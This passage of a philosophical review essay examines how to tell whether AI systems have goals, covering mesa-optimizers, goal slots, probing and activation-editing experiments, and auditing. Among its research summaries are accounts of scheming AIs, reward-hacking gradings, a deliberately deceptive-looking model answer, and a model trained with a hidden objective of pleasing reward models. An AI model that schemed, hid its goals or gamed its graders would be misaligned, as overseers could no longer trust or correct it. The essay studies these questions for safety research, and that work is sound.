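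As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing AI agents in realistic simulations. Researchers could then study features such as persistence without attributing mental states to the agents. This would be useful for finding dangerous behaviour. But to say that an agent persisted, we need some idea of what it was trying to bring about, so a description of the simulation's results may attribute a goal to the agent after all.

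### Ability and willingness

The stone is an extreme case of a common problem. A system may fail to achieve a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues address this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, the researchers estimate a model's relevant abilities in controlled settings, compute the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compare the model's actual behaviour on the task with it.

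Suppose a model has to find the cheapest of 20 flights. We separately test how accurately it reads and compares prices, and calculate from the results that it would find the cheapest flight 90% of the time if it checked them all. If it actually finds it 60% of the time, its abilities alone don't explain the shortfall. Perhaps it stops after looking at a few flights. If a weaker model's abilities would let it succeed only 50% of the time, and it does succeed that often, it is using its abilities more fully despite its worse results.

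This approach measures how far a model pursues an instructed goal. If the model falls short, we still don't know what else it is pursuing, if anything. A person who stops after checking five flights might be lazy, or might want to get on with another task. The measure also depends on an accurate estimate of the model's ability. If a model can compare two prices in a short test but loses track in a long list, we could mistake a lack of ability for a lack of effort.

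### Different beliefs and goals, same behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the mouse knows where the cheese is. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it believes as well as what it wants. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right.

The problem also arises when beliefs and desires come in degrees. Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains food. One possible description is that the agent thinks the food is equally likely to be in either box but values food from the left box at 3 and food from the right box at 1. The expected values of opening the boxes are then

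$$0.5 \times 3 = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

Another description is that it values all food at 2 but thinks there is a 75% chance that the food is on the left:

$$0.75 \times 2 = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$$

Both descriptions give the same expected values, so they make the same predictions about this choice, even if the agent chooses with some randomness. We can invent more such pairs, because a stronger belief can always make up for a weaker desire.

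Further experiments can help. If we put food in both boxes and let the agent see it, the first description predicts that the agent will choose the left box, and the second predicts that it won't care. But this works only if the agent believes what we show it. We can often safely assume this of animals, but with language models, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many different combinations of the two could explain a model's actions.

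Changing what a model reads does not reliably change what it believes, because the model may take a description of a situation either as true or as an invitation to play a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes two examples with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, Gemini played a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. It replied in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction and not trying to fool anyone. In the other, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it was hard to get it to drop the claim. According to the paper, this instruction may have changed what Gemini believed it was, in which case it wasn't lying.

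Højmark and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a grader. Training of this kind doesn't avoid the problem, because it sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, especially when the belief is implausible, so researchers still have to check what the model believes by the same methods they would use for any other model.

Observing more behaviour can still rule out some interpretations. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and asks for a single-letter answer. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception. But it often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to make the user believe the wrong answer would have had good reason to leave this out. Gemma may instead have been trying both to refuse the request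 and to follow the instruction to give a single letter.

Feasible experiments may still fail to distinguish some pairs of belief and goal. An interpretationist can say that there is then no further fact about which pair the system has. This is reasonable when the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. It is much less attractive when they differ only in situations that nobody can safely create, such as one in which a model really could take control of a company's computers. Which description is correct matters a great deal in such a situation, but the model's past behaviour fits both.

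### Fact, bias or useful fiction

Biologists face similar problems when they say that a salmon is trying to reach the stream where it hatched. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, compares three ways of understanding such statements. They may state objective facts, express a human tendency to see purposes everywhere, or be useful without being literally true. He thinks the right reading differs from one part of biology to another.

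Okasha is sceptical of broad definitions that count a tadpole's development and a salmon's journey as the same kind of thing. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that goal-directed processes reach their endpoint by various routes and despite disturbances. This criterion is hard to state in a way that excludes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, or that covers a salmon whose stream has dried up. Okasha concludes that the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals, and that goal-directed processes form an objective kind only if they share something internal. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint.

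He is more favourable to the idea that some animals have goals in a psychological sense. Scrub jays delay hiding food when other birds are watching, and it is hard to explain this without attributing beliefs and desires to them. Portia spiders also seem to plan the long detours they take to reach prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, but experiments have shown that they decide where to go at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision. Someone who attributed a plan to the spider could predict many of its detours but would still misunderstand how it finds its way. Interpretationists could reply that the rule is the better explanation because it also predicts where the spider will go wrong.

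The third case is evolutionary biology, where researchers may say that female rats kill malformed pups because they don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha thinks such talk is metaphorical but useful, because most of an organism's traits contribute to a single end, its survival and reproduction. He calls this "unity of purpose", and the metaphor misleads when an organism lacks it. For example, an ant infected with a certain parasite climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clings there, which helps the parasite get into a sheep. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served the ant's own goals would not understand why it climbed.

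Trained systems may also lack a unified purpose. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates fell once the agent had passed through the end wall, but the actor kept going. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, a single score for each object predicted most of an agent's choices, so it was reasonable to treat the agent as having one set of preferences. A language model that has gone through several rounds of training could resemble either agent. Researchers can test whether a goal that predicts the model's behaviour in one kind of task also predicts it in others.

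Dung describes agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, ability to plan, and ability to act for reasons. Meeting Dennett's criterion gives a system only the lowest level of goal-directedness. A table fails the criterion because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. A chess program passes because we can sometimes understand it better by assuming that it wants to capture a queen.

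On Dung's account, to be highly goal-directed, a system must represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and choose on that basis. Otherwise it acts from habit. Okasha describes experiments by Anthony Dickinson that test for this difference in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it is acting from habit.

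Dung's scheme is useful because people who disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent may agree on where it falls on each dimension. But the minimal level doesn't require much. Dung writes that the best way to predict a large language model that has had only general training is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats a similar goal, reducing the training loss, as too abstract to expect a model to have it in mind.

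In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher defends the view that AI agents exist only according to a fiction. On this view, we can say that an AI agent is responsible for a decision without believing that the agent exists, just as we can say that Spiderman saved New York without believing in Spiderman. The developers are the storytellers, and the character they create may have goals. Fisher is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, and thinks the fiction is useful because it can specify who or what should be held responsible for a harmful result.

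Fisher's view works quite well for the personality a company gives its chatbot, but not for unplanned goals. No storyteller wrote that the CoinRun agent wants to go right, and researchers had to find out what it would do when the coin moved. Someone could extend Fisher's view by letting researchers add such goals to the story as they discover them, but would then need to explain why this fiction, unlike most others, lets us predict what a real machine will do in situations nobody has described.

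A more radical proposal from AI safety research is to stop attributing objectives to AI systems when we forecast what future systems will do. To use objectives in these forecasts, we would need a definition that future systems are likely to satisfy and that lets us predict their behaviour in new situations, and it is hard to find one that does both. If an objective is anything that fits a system's behaviour in training, there will usually be many, and they will imply different behaviour in new situations. If it is a simple goal that fits the system's behaviour everywhere, knowing it would tell us a lot about what the system will do, but we have no strong argument that training must produce systems with such goals. The proposal is instead to describe directly what the system did in training, what we expect it to do in the new situation, and why.

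Critics object that we could say the same about people, and that it would be absurd to stop talking about people's goals. Defenders reply that we have long experience of other people and can draw on our knowledge of ourselves, whereas we have much less to go on with AI systems. This is a good reason to be cautious about confident forecasts, and it helps to ask for the prediction itself. But we also have to give a reason for the prediction, and sometimes the best one may be that the system is trying to bring something about. If we expect a model to hide a mistake because in many different tests it has changed its behaviour to please its grader, we are attributing a goal to it, even if we avoid the word "objective".

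## Goals as states inside the network

On a stricter view than interpretationism, a system has a goal only if one of its internal states represents an outcome and guides its actions towards that outcome. Suppose a model changes its behaviour in ways that please its grader. On this view, it has a goal if it contains a state that represents the grader's approval and steers what it does, but not if it contains only many habits that together produce the same behaviour.

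This condition gives sensible answers in some cases where predictive success did not. Block's enormous table of stored replies has no state that represents an outcome, so it has no goals, even if we could predict its output well by pretending that it did. A marble in a bowl has none either. But under this condition behaviour is only evidence of a goal, and someone has to look inside the system to establish whether it has one. Researchers can do this far more thoroughly with a network than with a brain. They can record all its activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes a particular input, and they can change any of these numbers and let the network continue running.

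### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a demanding version of the condition. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A chess program that lists its moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a shape that would work.

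A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. They mean only that the network runs a search, not that it contains a smaller agent.

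The mesa-objective is whatever internal objective happened to produce good results in training. No programmer writes it, and it may differ from the training objective. For example, if the CoinRun agent searched for routes to the right-hand end of each level, reaching that end would be its mesa-objective, even though it was rewarded only for collecting coins.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioral objective", which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this isn't useful. The same kind of inference assigned a reward function to the machine that always prints "q". Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so they don't have to say that either object has a goal.

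But their definition may exclude too much. A person catching a ball is trying to catch it, but probably doesn't compare a list of possible arm movements first. A network could similarly have a state that represents an outcome and directly affects its choice of action, without any search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. So if researchers looked for a search process in the CoinRun agent and found none, they would have shown that it is not a mesa-optimizer, but not that it has no goal.

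The definition also dates from before language models routinely reasoned in writing. A model that writes out three plans, compares them and picks one is searching, but part of the search takes place in the text. That part counts as internal only if we take the system to include the text as well as the network.

### The goal slot

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume a further division inside the system, between a "goal slot" that holds the model's goal and a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains the knowledge and reasoning the model uses to achieve it. Joe Carlsmith describes this division in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether a model might scheme, meaning behave well during training only so that it can gain power later. On this view, if training replaced "coins" with "gems" in the slot, the model would use the same engine to pursue gems, with no loss of skill.

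Carlsmith calls a system that really has this division cleanly goal-directed. In a messily goal-directed system, behaviour comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and nobody could neatly separate what the system wants from what it believes or can do. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, as if they had a general-purpose engine. But they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar, and a bond trader with excellent instincts may do badly when she starts trading crypto.

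He expects advanced AI systems to be somewhat messy too. Having to do a wide variety of tasks favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while having to do a narrow range of tasks quickly favours rules of thumb. If a system's wants and skills are mixed together, changing the wants may damage the skills. In one of his examples, two equally strong and intelligent people apply for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who plans to give away his wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse, however sincerely he tries, because his compassion keeps interfering.

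A system can meet the stricter condition without having a goal slot. A messy system could have many states that each represent some outcome and guide action for a while, as the sight of the jar does. It would have goals, but perhaps no single one that explained most of its behaviour. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction between clean and messy systems. He also names confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be going wrong.

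### The argument against goal realism

Some critics reject the picture altogether. They call it "goal realism", the view that a system's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain that behaviour. They instead hold "goal reductionism", the view that talk about goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns rules of thumb that different situations activate, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

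The critics were responding to an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training because doing so could help it get power later. The argument is that a very wide range of goals would give a model this reason to behave well, while only a few goals amount to wanting to do the training task for its own sake. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest models.

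They point out that the same kind of counting gives absurd results elsewhere. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting all the training examples right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

Nearly all the functions that fit the network's training examples get almost all other sums wrong. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing about addition beyond its examples, but it did learn to solve new problems. Counting possibilities is therefore uninformative unless we know that training doesn't favour some of them.

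The critics also attack goal realism, the view that a system's goal comes first and its behaviour follows, because a defender of the original argument could use it to justify counting goals instead of behaviours. One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot would be inefficient. If the rest of the network could serve any goal, it would have to retain knowledge that is useless for the present one. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

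Another reason is that an objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. Suppose a hospital's planning program uses a language model to generate many treatment plans, uses a second network to estimate the risk that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The program has an explicit inner objective and searches for plans that meet it. As the number of plans grows, the critics expect it to pick plans that exploit mistakes in the second network, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. They do not expect it to find ever more cunning ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, because nothing in the second network's training would make that network give such a plan an extreme score.

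Defenders of inner goals have replied to both points. Evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they have hearts, livers and other fairly separate parts, so training a network as a whole doesn't rule out a separate part for goals. As for the hospital, one defender largely accepts that an inner objective need not correspond to anything in the world, but expects training to bring the two closer. He also argues that a commitment to explaining high-level things in terms of simpler ones doesn't favour behaviour over mechanism. A goal could reduce to some arrangement inside the network, just as a gas's temperature reduces to the motion of its molecules, not to thermometer readings.

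The same defender compares goal reductionism to behaviourism, which psychologists gave up. The critics respond that behaviourism suits AI better than people, since common training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. This response is weak because an algorithm can change the probability of an action only by changing the weights, and the dispute is over what those changes build inside the network.

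The critics' stronger objection is that nobody has defined "search" or "modularity" precisely. The defender concedes this but says a concept can be sound before anyone has defined it well. He also has low confidence that the network designs used in 2024 favoured general-purpose search.

The critics make a good case against counting goals, and also against assuming that a system will achieve whatever looks like an objective inside it. But their hospital example counts against reducing goals to behaviour. With only ten plans to choose from, the program might behave like a sensible planner, and nobody watching it would foresee the endless cleaning. The critics could foresee it because they knew the program contained a scoring network and knew what kinds of mistakes such networks make.

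### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have a folk psychology, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of the kind people ordinarily attribute to one another. They set two requirements that nearly every theory of belief and desire includes in some form, without assuming any one design of mind. A system needs internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.

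For the first requirement, they collect five conditions from rival philosophical theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five. To illustrate the fourth, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, trained only on text, was given a few examples matching shades of red to numerical colour codes. It could then match shades of blue to their codes too, which suggests that the relations between its colour concepts resemble the relations between colours.

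They conclude that language models meet the first requirement, having robust representations, and that the second is still an open question. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, runs tests and tries something else when its plan fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. But its objective comes from the user's prompt, it usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in wording can change what it does.

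The first of these reservations is weak, because an employee who books a flight at her manager's request is still trying to book a flight. Instability is more troubling, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have a psychology. If a slight change in wording makes a model pursue something else, it is hard to say that the model was using whatever means it could to reach one end. They mention that the varied behaviour might all serve one steady aim, such as pleasing the user. This would need independent evidence, because almost any reply can look like an attempt to please somebody.

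Even if a model definitely met the first requirement, that wouldn't show that it has goals, since a street map also represents a city in detail and has none. A state that represents how things are is more like a belief. To find a goal, researchers have to identify a state that represents how things are to become, or at least something that turns a representation into a target. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to resolve for people who hold that beliefs and desires are internal states, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. But those internals consist of billions of numbers, and working out what they do is much harder than recording them.

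### Reading a state and changing it

The usual way to look for a representation is to train a probe, a small additional program, to predict something from a network's activations. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

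This doesn't prove that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to work out the position. Or the network might track the board while the probe relies on other information in the activations that the network never uses.

Suppose an agent moves toward a coin, and its activations include two numbers, A and B, that are both 1 when the coin is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The part of the network that chooses the agent's move receives A but not B. A probe that reads B will locate the coin perfectly. But when the coin is on the left, changing B from 1 to 0 won't affect the agent's move, while changing A from 1 to 0 will make it go right. Only A guides the agent, and we can't discover this just by reading the two numbers,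 because their values always match.

Li and colleagues therefore edited Othello-GPT's activations to change the colour that the probe decoded for a square. The network's predictions of the next move changed to match the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, but it may not rely on the representation entirely, since later research suggests that a collection of rules of thumb also contributes to its predictions.

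A large enough edit can damage a network, so that its behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to what the researchers think they edited. To check for this, they need comparison edits of a similar kind that should make no difference. An edit may also have no effect only because the network stores the same information in several places.

Newer methods depend less on a researcher's guess about what to look for. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many recurring patterns without labelled examples. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku got from a prompt to its answer. When the model wrote rhyming verse, patterns for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. This comes close to meeting the stricter condition on a small scale, because a state that represents how the line will end helps determine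 the words that lead there. But this "goal" lasts for only a line of verse, and the worry about learned goals concerns ones that persist across tasks.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in 2026. These are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. Goldstein and Levinstein report that oracles have uncovered undesirable tendencies that fine-tuning introduced into a model. Researchers can use an oracle's answers to decide where to look, but, as with a probe, part of an answer might come from what the oracle learned in its own training rather than from the activations.

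### Moving the cheese inside a network

An early attempt to apply these methods to a goal used another network from Langosco and colleagues' study of goal misgeneralization. They had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square area at the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for what inside the network produced this behaviour.

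Mini and colleagues first examined about 5,000 mazes with a square where the network had to choose between the two destinations. It went for the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the one between that square and the cheese, so the choice wasn't simply random. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different circumstances, and that being near the cheese helps activate one of them.

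About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The difference suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly, though not exclusively, through the position of the cheese.

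They then changed a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square, so that long paths would not score worse just for being long. For example, a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track it in ways they had not found. It was harder to make the network visit squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

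This is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because the researchers changed a state and the behaviour mostly followed. But the state they changed seems more like a belief than a goal. An edited network behaves like a mouse fooled by the smell of cheese, which goes to the wrong place because it still wants cheese. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, and the channels do represent the location of the thing the network heads for. But that location must be attractive because of how later parts of the network use the channels. A more direct test would make the network head for something else without changing its information about the cheese.

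The experiment also shows that a network can partly satisfy the stricter condition without, as far as anyone knows, being a mesa-optimizer. Mini and colleagues found states that guide the network to the cheese but did not report finding a search through possible routes. The network is tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million weights, and its internal grid conveniently resembles the maze.

### Classifiers for goal-directedness

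Instead of looking for one particular goal, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system is goal-directed in general. They begin with the idea of a sparse reward, which an agent gets in only a few situations, so that it has to plan ahead to reach them. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to have come from a procedure that produces good policies for sparse rewards than from one that produces good policies for rewards of all kinds:

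$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse})}{P(\pi \mid \text{any})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the probability that the policy came from the sparse procedure, if both procedures were equally likely to begin with. A trained classifier estimates p. If the estimate is 0.8, the policy's score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

Xu and Rivera used a rough analogue for a language model. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a loss that counted only one randomly chosen token in each text for some copies (sparse training) and every token for others. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. The classifier rated the one-token copies as the most likely to have had sparse training, followed by copies whose loss counted ten tokens, and then those whose loss counted every token.

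The classifier clearly detects something that carries over from one set of problems to another, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. An agent with a sparse reward has to plan ahead, whereas a model doesn't have to plan any further ahead to predict one random token than to predict all of them. Counting fewer tokens also gives the learning algorithm less information to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much the fine-tuning changed each copy. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the simplifications they made to apply their definition to large models may introduce confounding factors.

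Rajcic and Søgaard object to using classifiers to find goals in a network's internal states. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a classifier trained to detect a goal in some networks may fail to detect it in others. They also argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese even though its internal states represent its target only as something yellow.

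To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a fair test, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded in networks.

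The result doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The two groups of networks had learned the different tasks the researchers gave them, and anyone could have told them apart by running them on a few examples. The failure therefore shows a limit of those classifiers. The result also doesn't directly test Xu and Rivera's method, which used activations from copies of a single model. Raw weights from separately trained networks are harder to compare. For example, two hidden units and their connections can swap places without affecting any output, so the same skill can correspond to very different lists of weights.

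El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked how far an animal had got in a task, whatever the destination. Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that an animal may not need to represent its goal explicitly to reach it. If so, requiring a representation of the outcome might deny goals to some animals that plainly seem to have them. A defender of the stricter condition could reply that progress is always towards something, and that the mouse's brain must register what that is. The second claim is a prediction about brains that could turn out to be false.

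### A language model in a grid

More recent evidence comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, in which Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. They gave the model a text showing walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. They told the model what goal to pursue, so the experiment is about how a model pursues a goal, not whether training gave it one of its own.

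The model's behaviour hinted that something besides the instruction was influencing it. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up this key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. In 11-by-11 grids, a probe that could only compute weighted sums of the activations identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7%. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, especially about walls, but even in the largest grids the most likely positions for the model and its goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. The more powerful probe may have done better because the model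 stores the map in a complicated way, or because the probe computed more of the map itself.

Arghal and colleagues used the maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe, which behaviour alone couldn't show. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the reconstructed map. A model that moves towards where it thinks the goal is may have a goal but be confused about the grid. Some of these matches could be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good. The model's moves overall also fitted the real grid somewhat better than they fitted the map, so the map must be missing something that the model uses.

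Researchers also tried to read the model's plans from its activations, using a decoder that predicted the next ten moves all at once so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to help with the next. From activations after the model had reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about what the model will do several moves later. A model acting on a set of habits could produce the same result, because its future moves would also be predictable from the layout of the grid.

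Arghal and colleagues also tested whether editing the network's activations would change the model's move. They made pairs of small grids that differed in where the model or the goal was, so that the best move in one was never the best in the other. They then replaced activations from one grid with those from its partner. None of the 456 attempts with a single layer changed the model's move, even at the places in the text where the probes had worked.

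Replacing the activations in every layer at once did change the move, at the tokens that described the grid and at the token just before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 similar replacements that should not have affected the best move. But replacing every layer's activations for the description of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so we should expect the move to change. The experiment doesn't identify a particular state that represents the goal and steers the model.

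Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread over many layers, in which case a more elaborate edit could still reveal how the model uses it. So far, researchers can read a rough location of the goal from one layer of this model, but altering one layer doesn't redirect the model, whereas altering a single number often redirected the older maze network.

### A hidden objective that researchers planted

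These studies all concern simple destinations or broad tendencies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a more abstract goal that a language model did not reveal. They taught a model about various flaws in reward models, the networks that stand in for human judges during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. They describe its hidden objective as doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

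Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using between them sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Marks and colleagues knew the model's hidden objective in advance, so the exercise tested the investigators' methods and couldn't show whether language models ordinarily have hidden objectives. Similarly, a chemist may add a known amount of lead to a jar of water to find out whether a new test detects it, and a positive result is evidence that the test works but not that the town's water contains lead. Such checks are valuable because most proposed learned goals, including CoinRun's "move right", can't be compared with a known answer,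 so nobody can tell how often a method for finding them is right.

The teams investigated only a model with a hidden objective, so their success doesn't show how often they would report one in a model without it. Testing that would require a control model with no hidden objective. The planted objective was probably also easier to find than an accidental one. The researchers had planted it partly by training the model on documents about reward models. A team that found those documents had a strong clue, but no one would have written such documents for an accidental objective.

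The teams' answer agreed with that of the people who had trained the model, but those people could have been wrong about what their training achieved. The best evidence that they were right is that the model exploited flaws it had only learned about and had never practised exploiting. A state that represents what reward models like, and guides the model's replies, would explain this, while a separate habit for each rewarded flaw would not. Finding activations related to reward models supports this explanation. The evidence would be stronger if someone altered those activations to make the model favour something reward models dislike, and its replies changed to match.

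Auditors of a commercial model will have no designer's description to compare their answer with. They can still test a proposed goal by using it to predict how a particular edit will change the model's behaviour, or how the model will act in an untried situation, and then checking the prediction.

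## Which goal it is, and which thing has it

Suppose two auditors study the same model. One reports that its goal is to get high scores from reward models, and the other that its goal is to get approval from whoever is judging it. They may have described one goal twice or found two different goals. They may also disagree about what has the goal, if one means the network and the other means the helpful character that users talk to. Both questions depend on co-application conditions, the rules for when two uses of a term refer to the same thing. Until the auditors settle these rules, they can't say how many goals the model has or what someone would have to change to remove one.

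### When two descriptions name one goal

Suppose a mouse runs to a piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later. They call this the problem of granularity. More generally, one person might describe the state a system pursues with a list of propositions, p₁ to pₙ, and another might add one more, pₙ₊₁. Rajcic and Søgaard think that it is very hard to tell which list is right without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

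Experiments can remove much of this uncertainty. To test whether a condition is part of the goal, we offer the mouse something that meets every condition on the list except that one. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse goes for it just as readily, it didn't want that particular piece. Ten conditions that may or may not belong to the goal give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible goals, but ten experiments are enough to identify the right one if each gives a clear answer and the conditions don't interact. Sometimes they will interact. A mouse might accept stale cheese nearby and fresh cheese far away but refuse stale cheese far away, and we would miss this if we changed only one condition at a time.

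Which goal an agent has may also be a matter of degree. The goals "an object of that shape and colour", "anything of that shape" and "anything of that colour" all fitted the training of Brown and Young's maze agents, and in tests both shape and colour influenced what the agents chose. We can describe such an agent better by how much it favours each feature than by a list of conditions its goal must meet.

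Some descriptions call for the same choices in every possible situation, such as "reach the end of the level" and "reach the end of the level while seven is a prime number". No test could separate these, and it seems harmless to count them as one goal. In other cases, the system may have no settled preference. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether granting a mouse legal rights to the cheese would satisfy its goal of obtaining it. A mouse has no idea of legal rights, so there is probably no answer. People's goals are vague too. Someone who wants an ice cream may never have considered whether frozen yoghurt would do, but she still wants an ice cream. The granularity problem therefore shows that goals can be vague, not that systems lack them. The two auditors' disagreement is better defined, and they can test it, because their descriptions predict different behaviour when the judge is a person.

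Counting a network's internal states wouldn't establish how many goals it has. Mini and colleagues found, in their maze network, 11 channels that tracked the cheese, but that doesn't mean the network had 11 goals involving the cheese.

Two descriptions can refer to the same event without naming the same goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Killing the pedestrian and killing the uncle were the same event, but Louis had planned only to kill his uncle, and he didn't intend to run anyone over. So to describe a system's goal correctly, we need to know how the system classifies things, and we often don't know that for a neural network.

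### Ends, means and side effects

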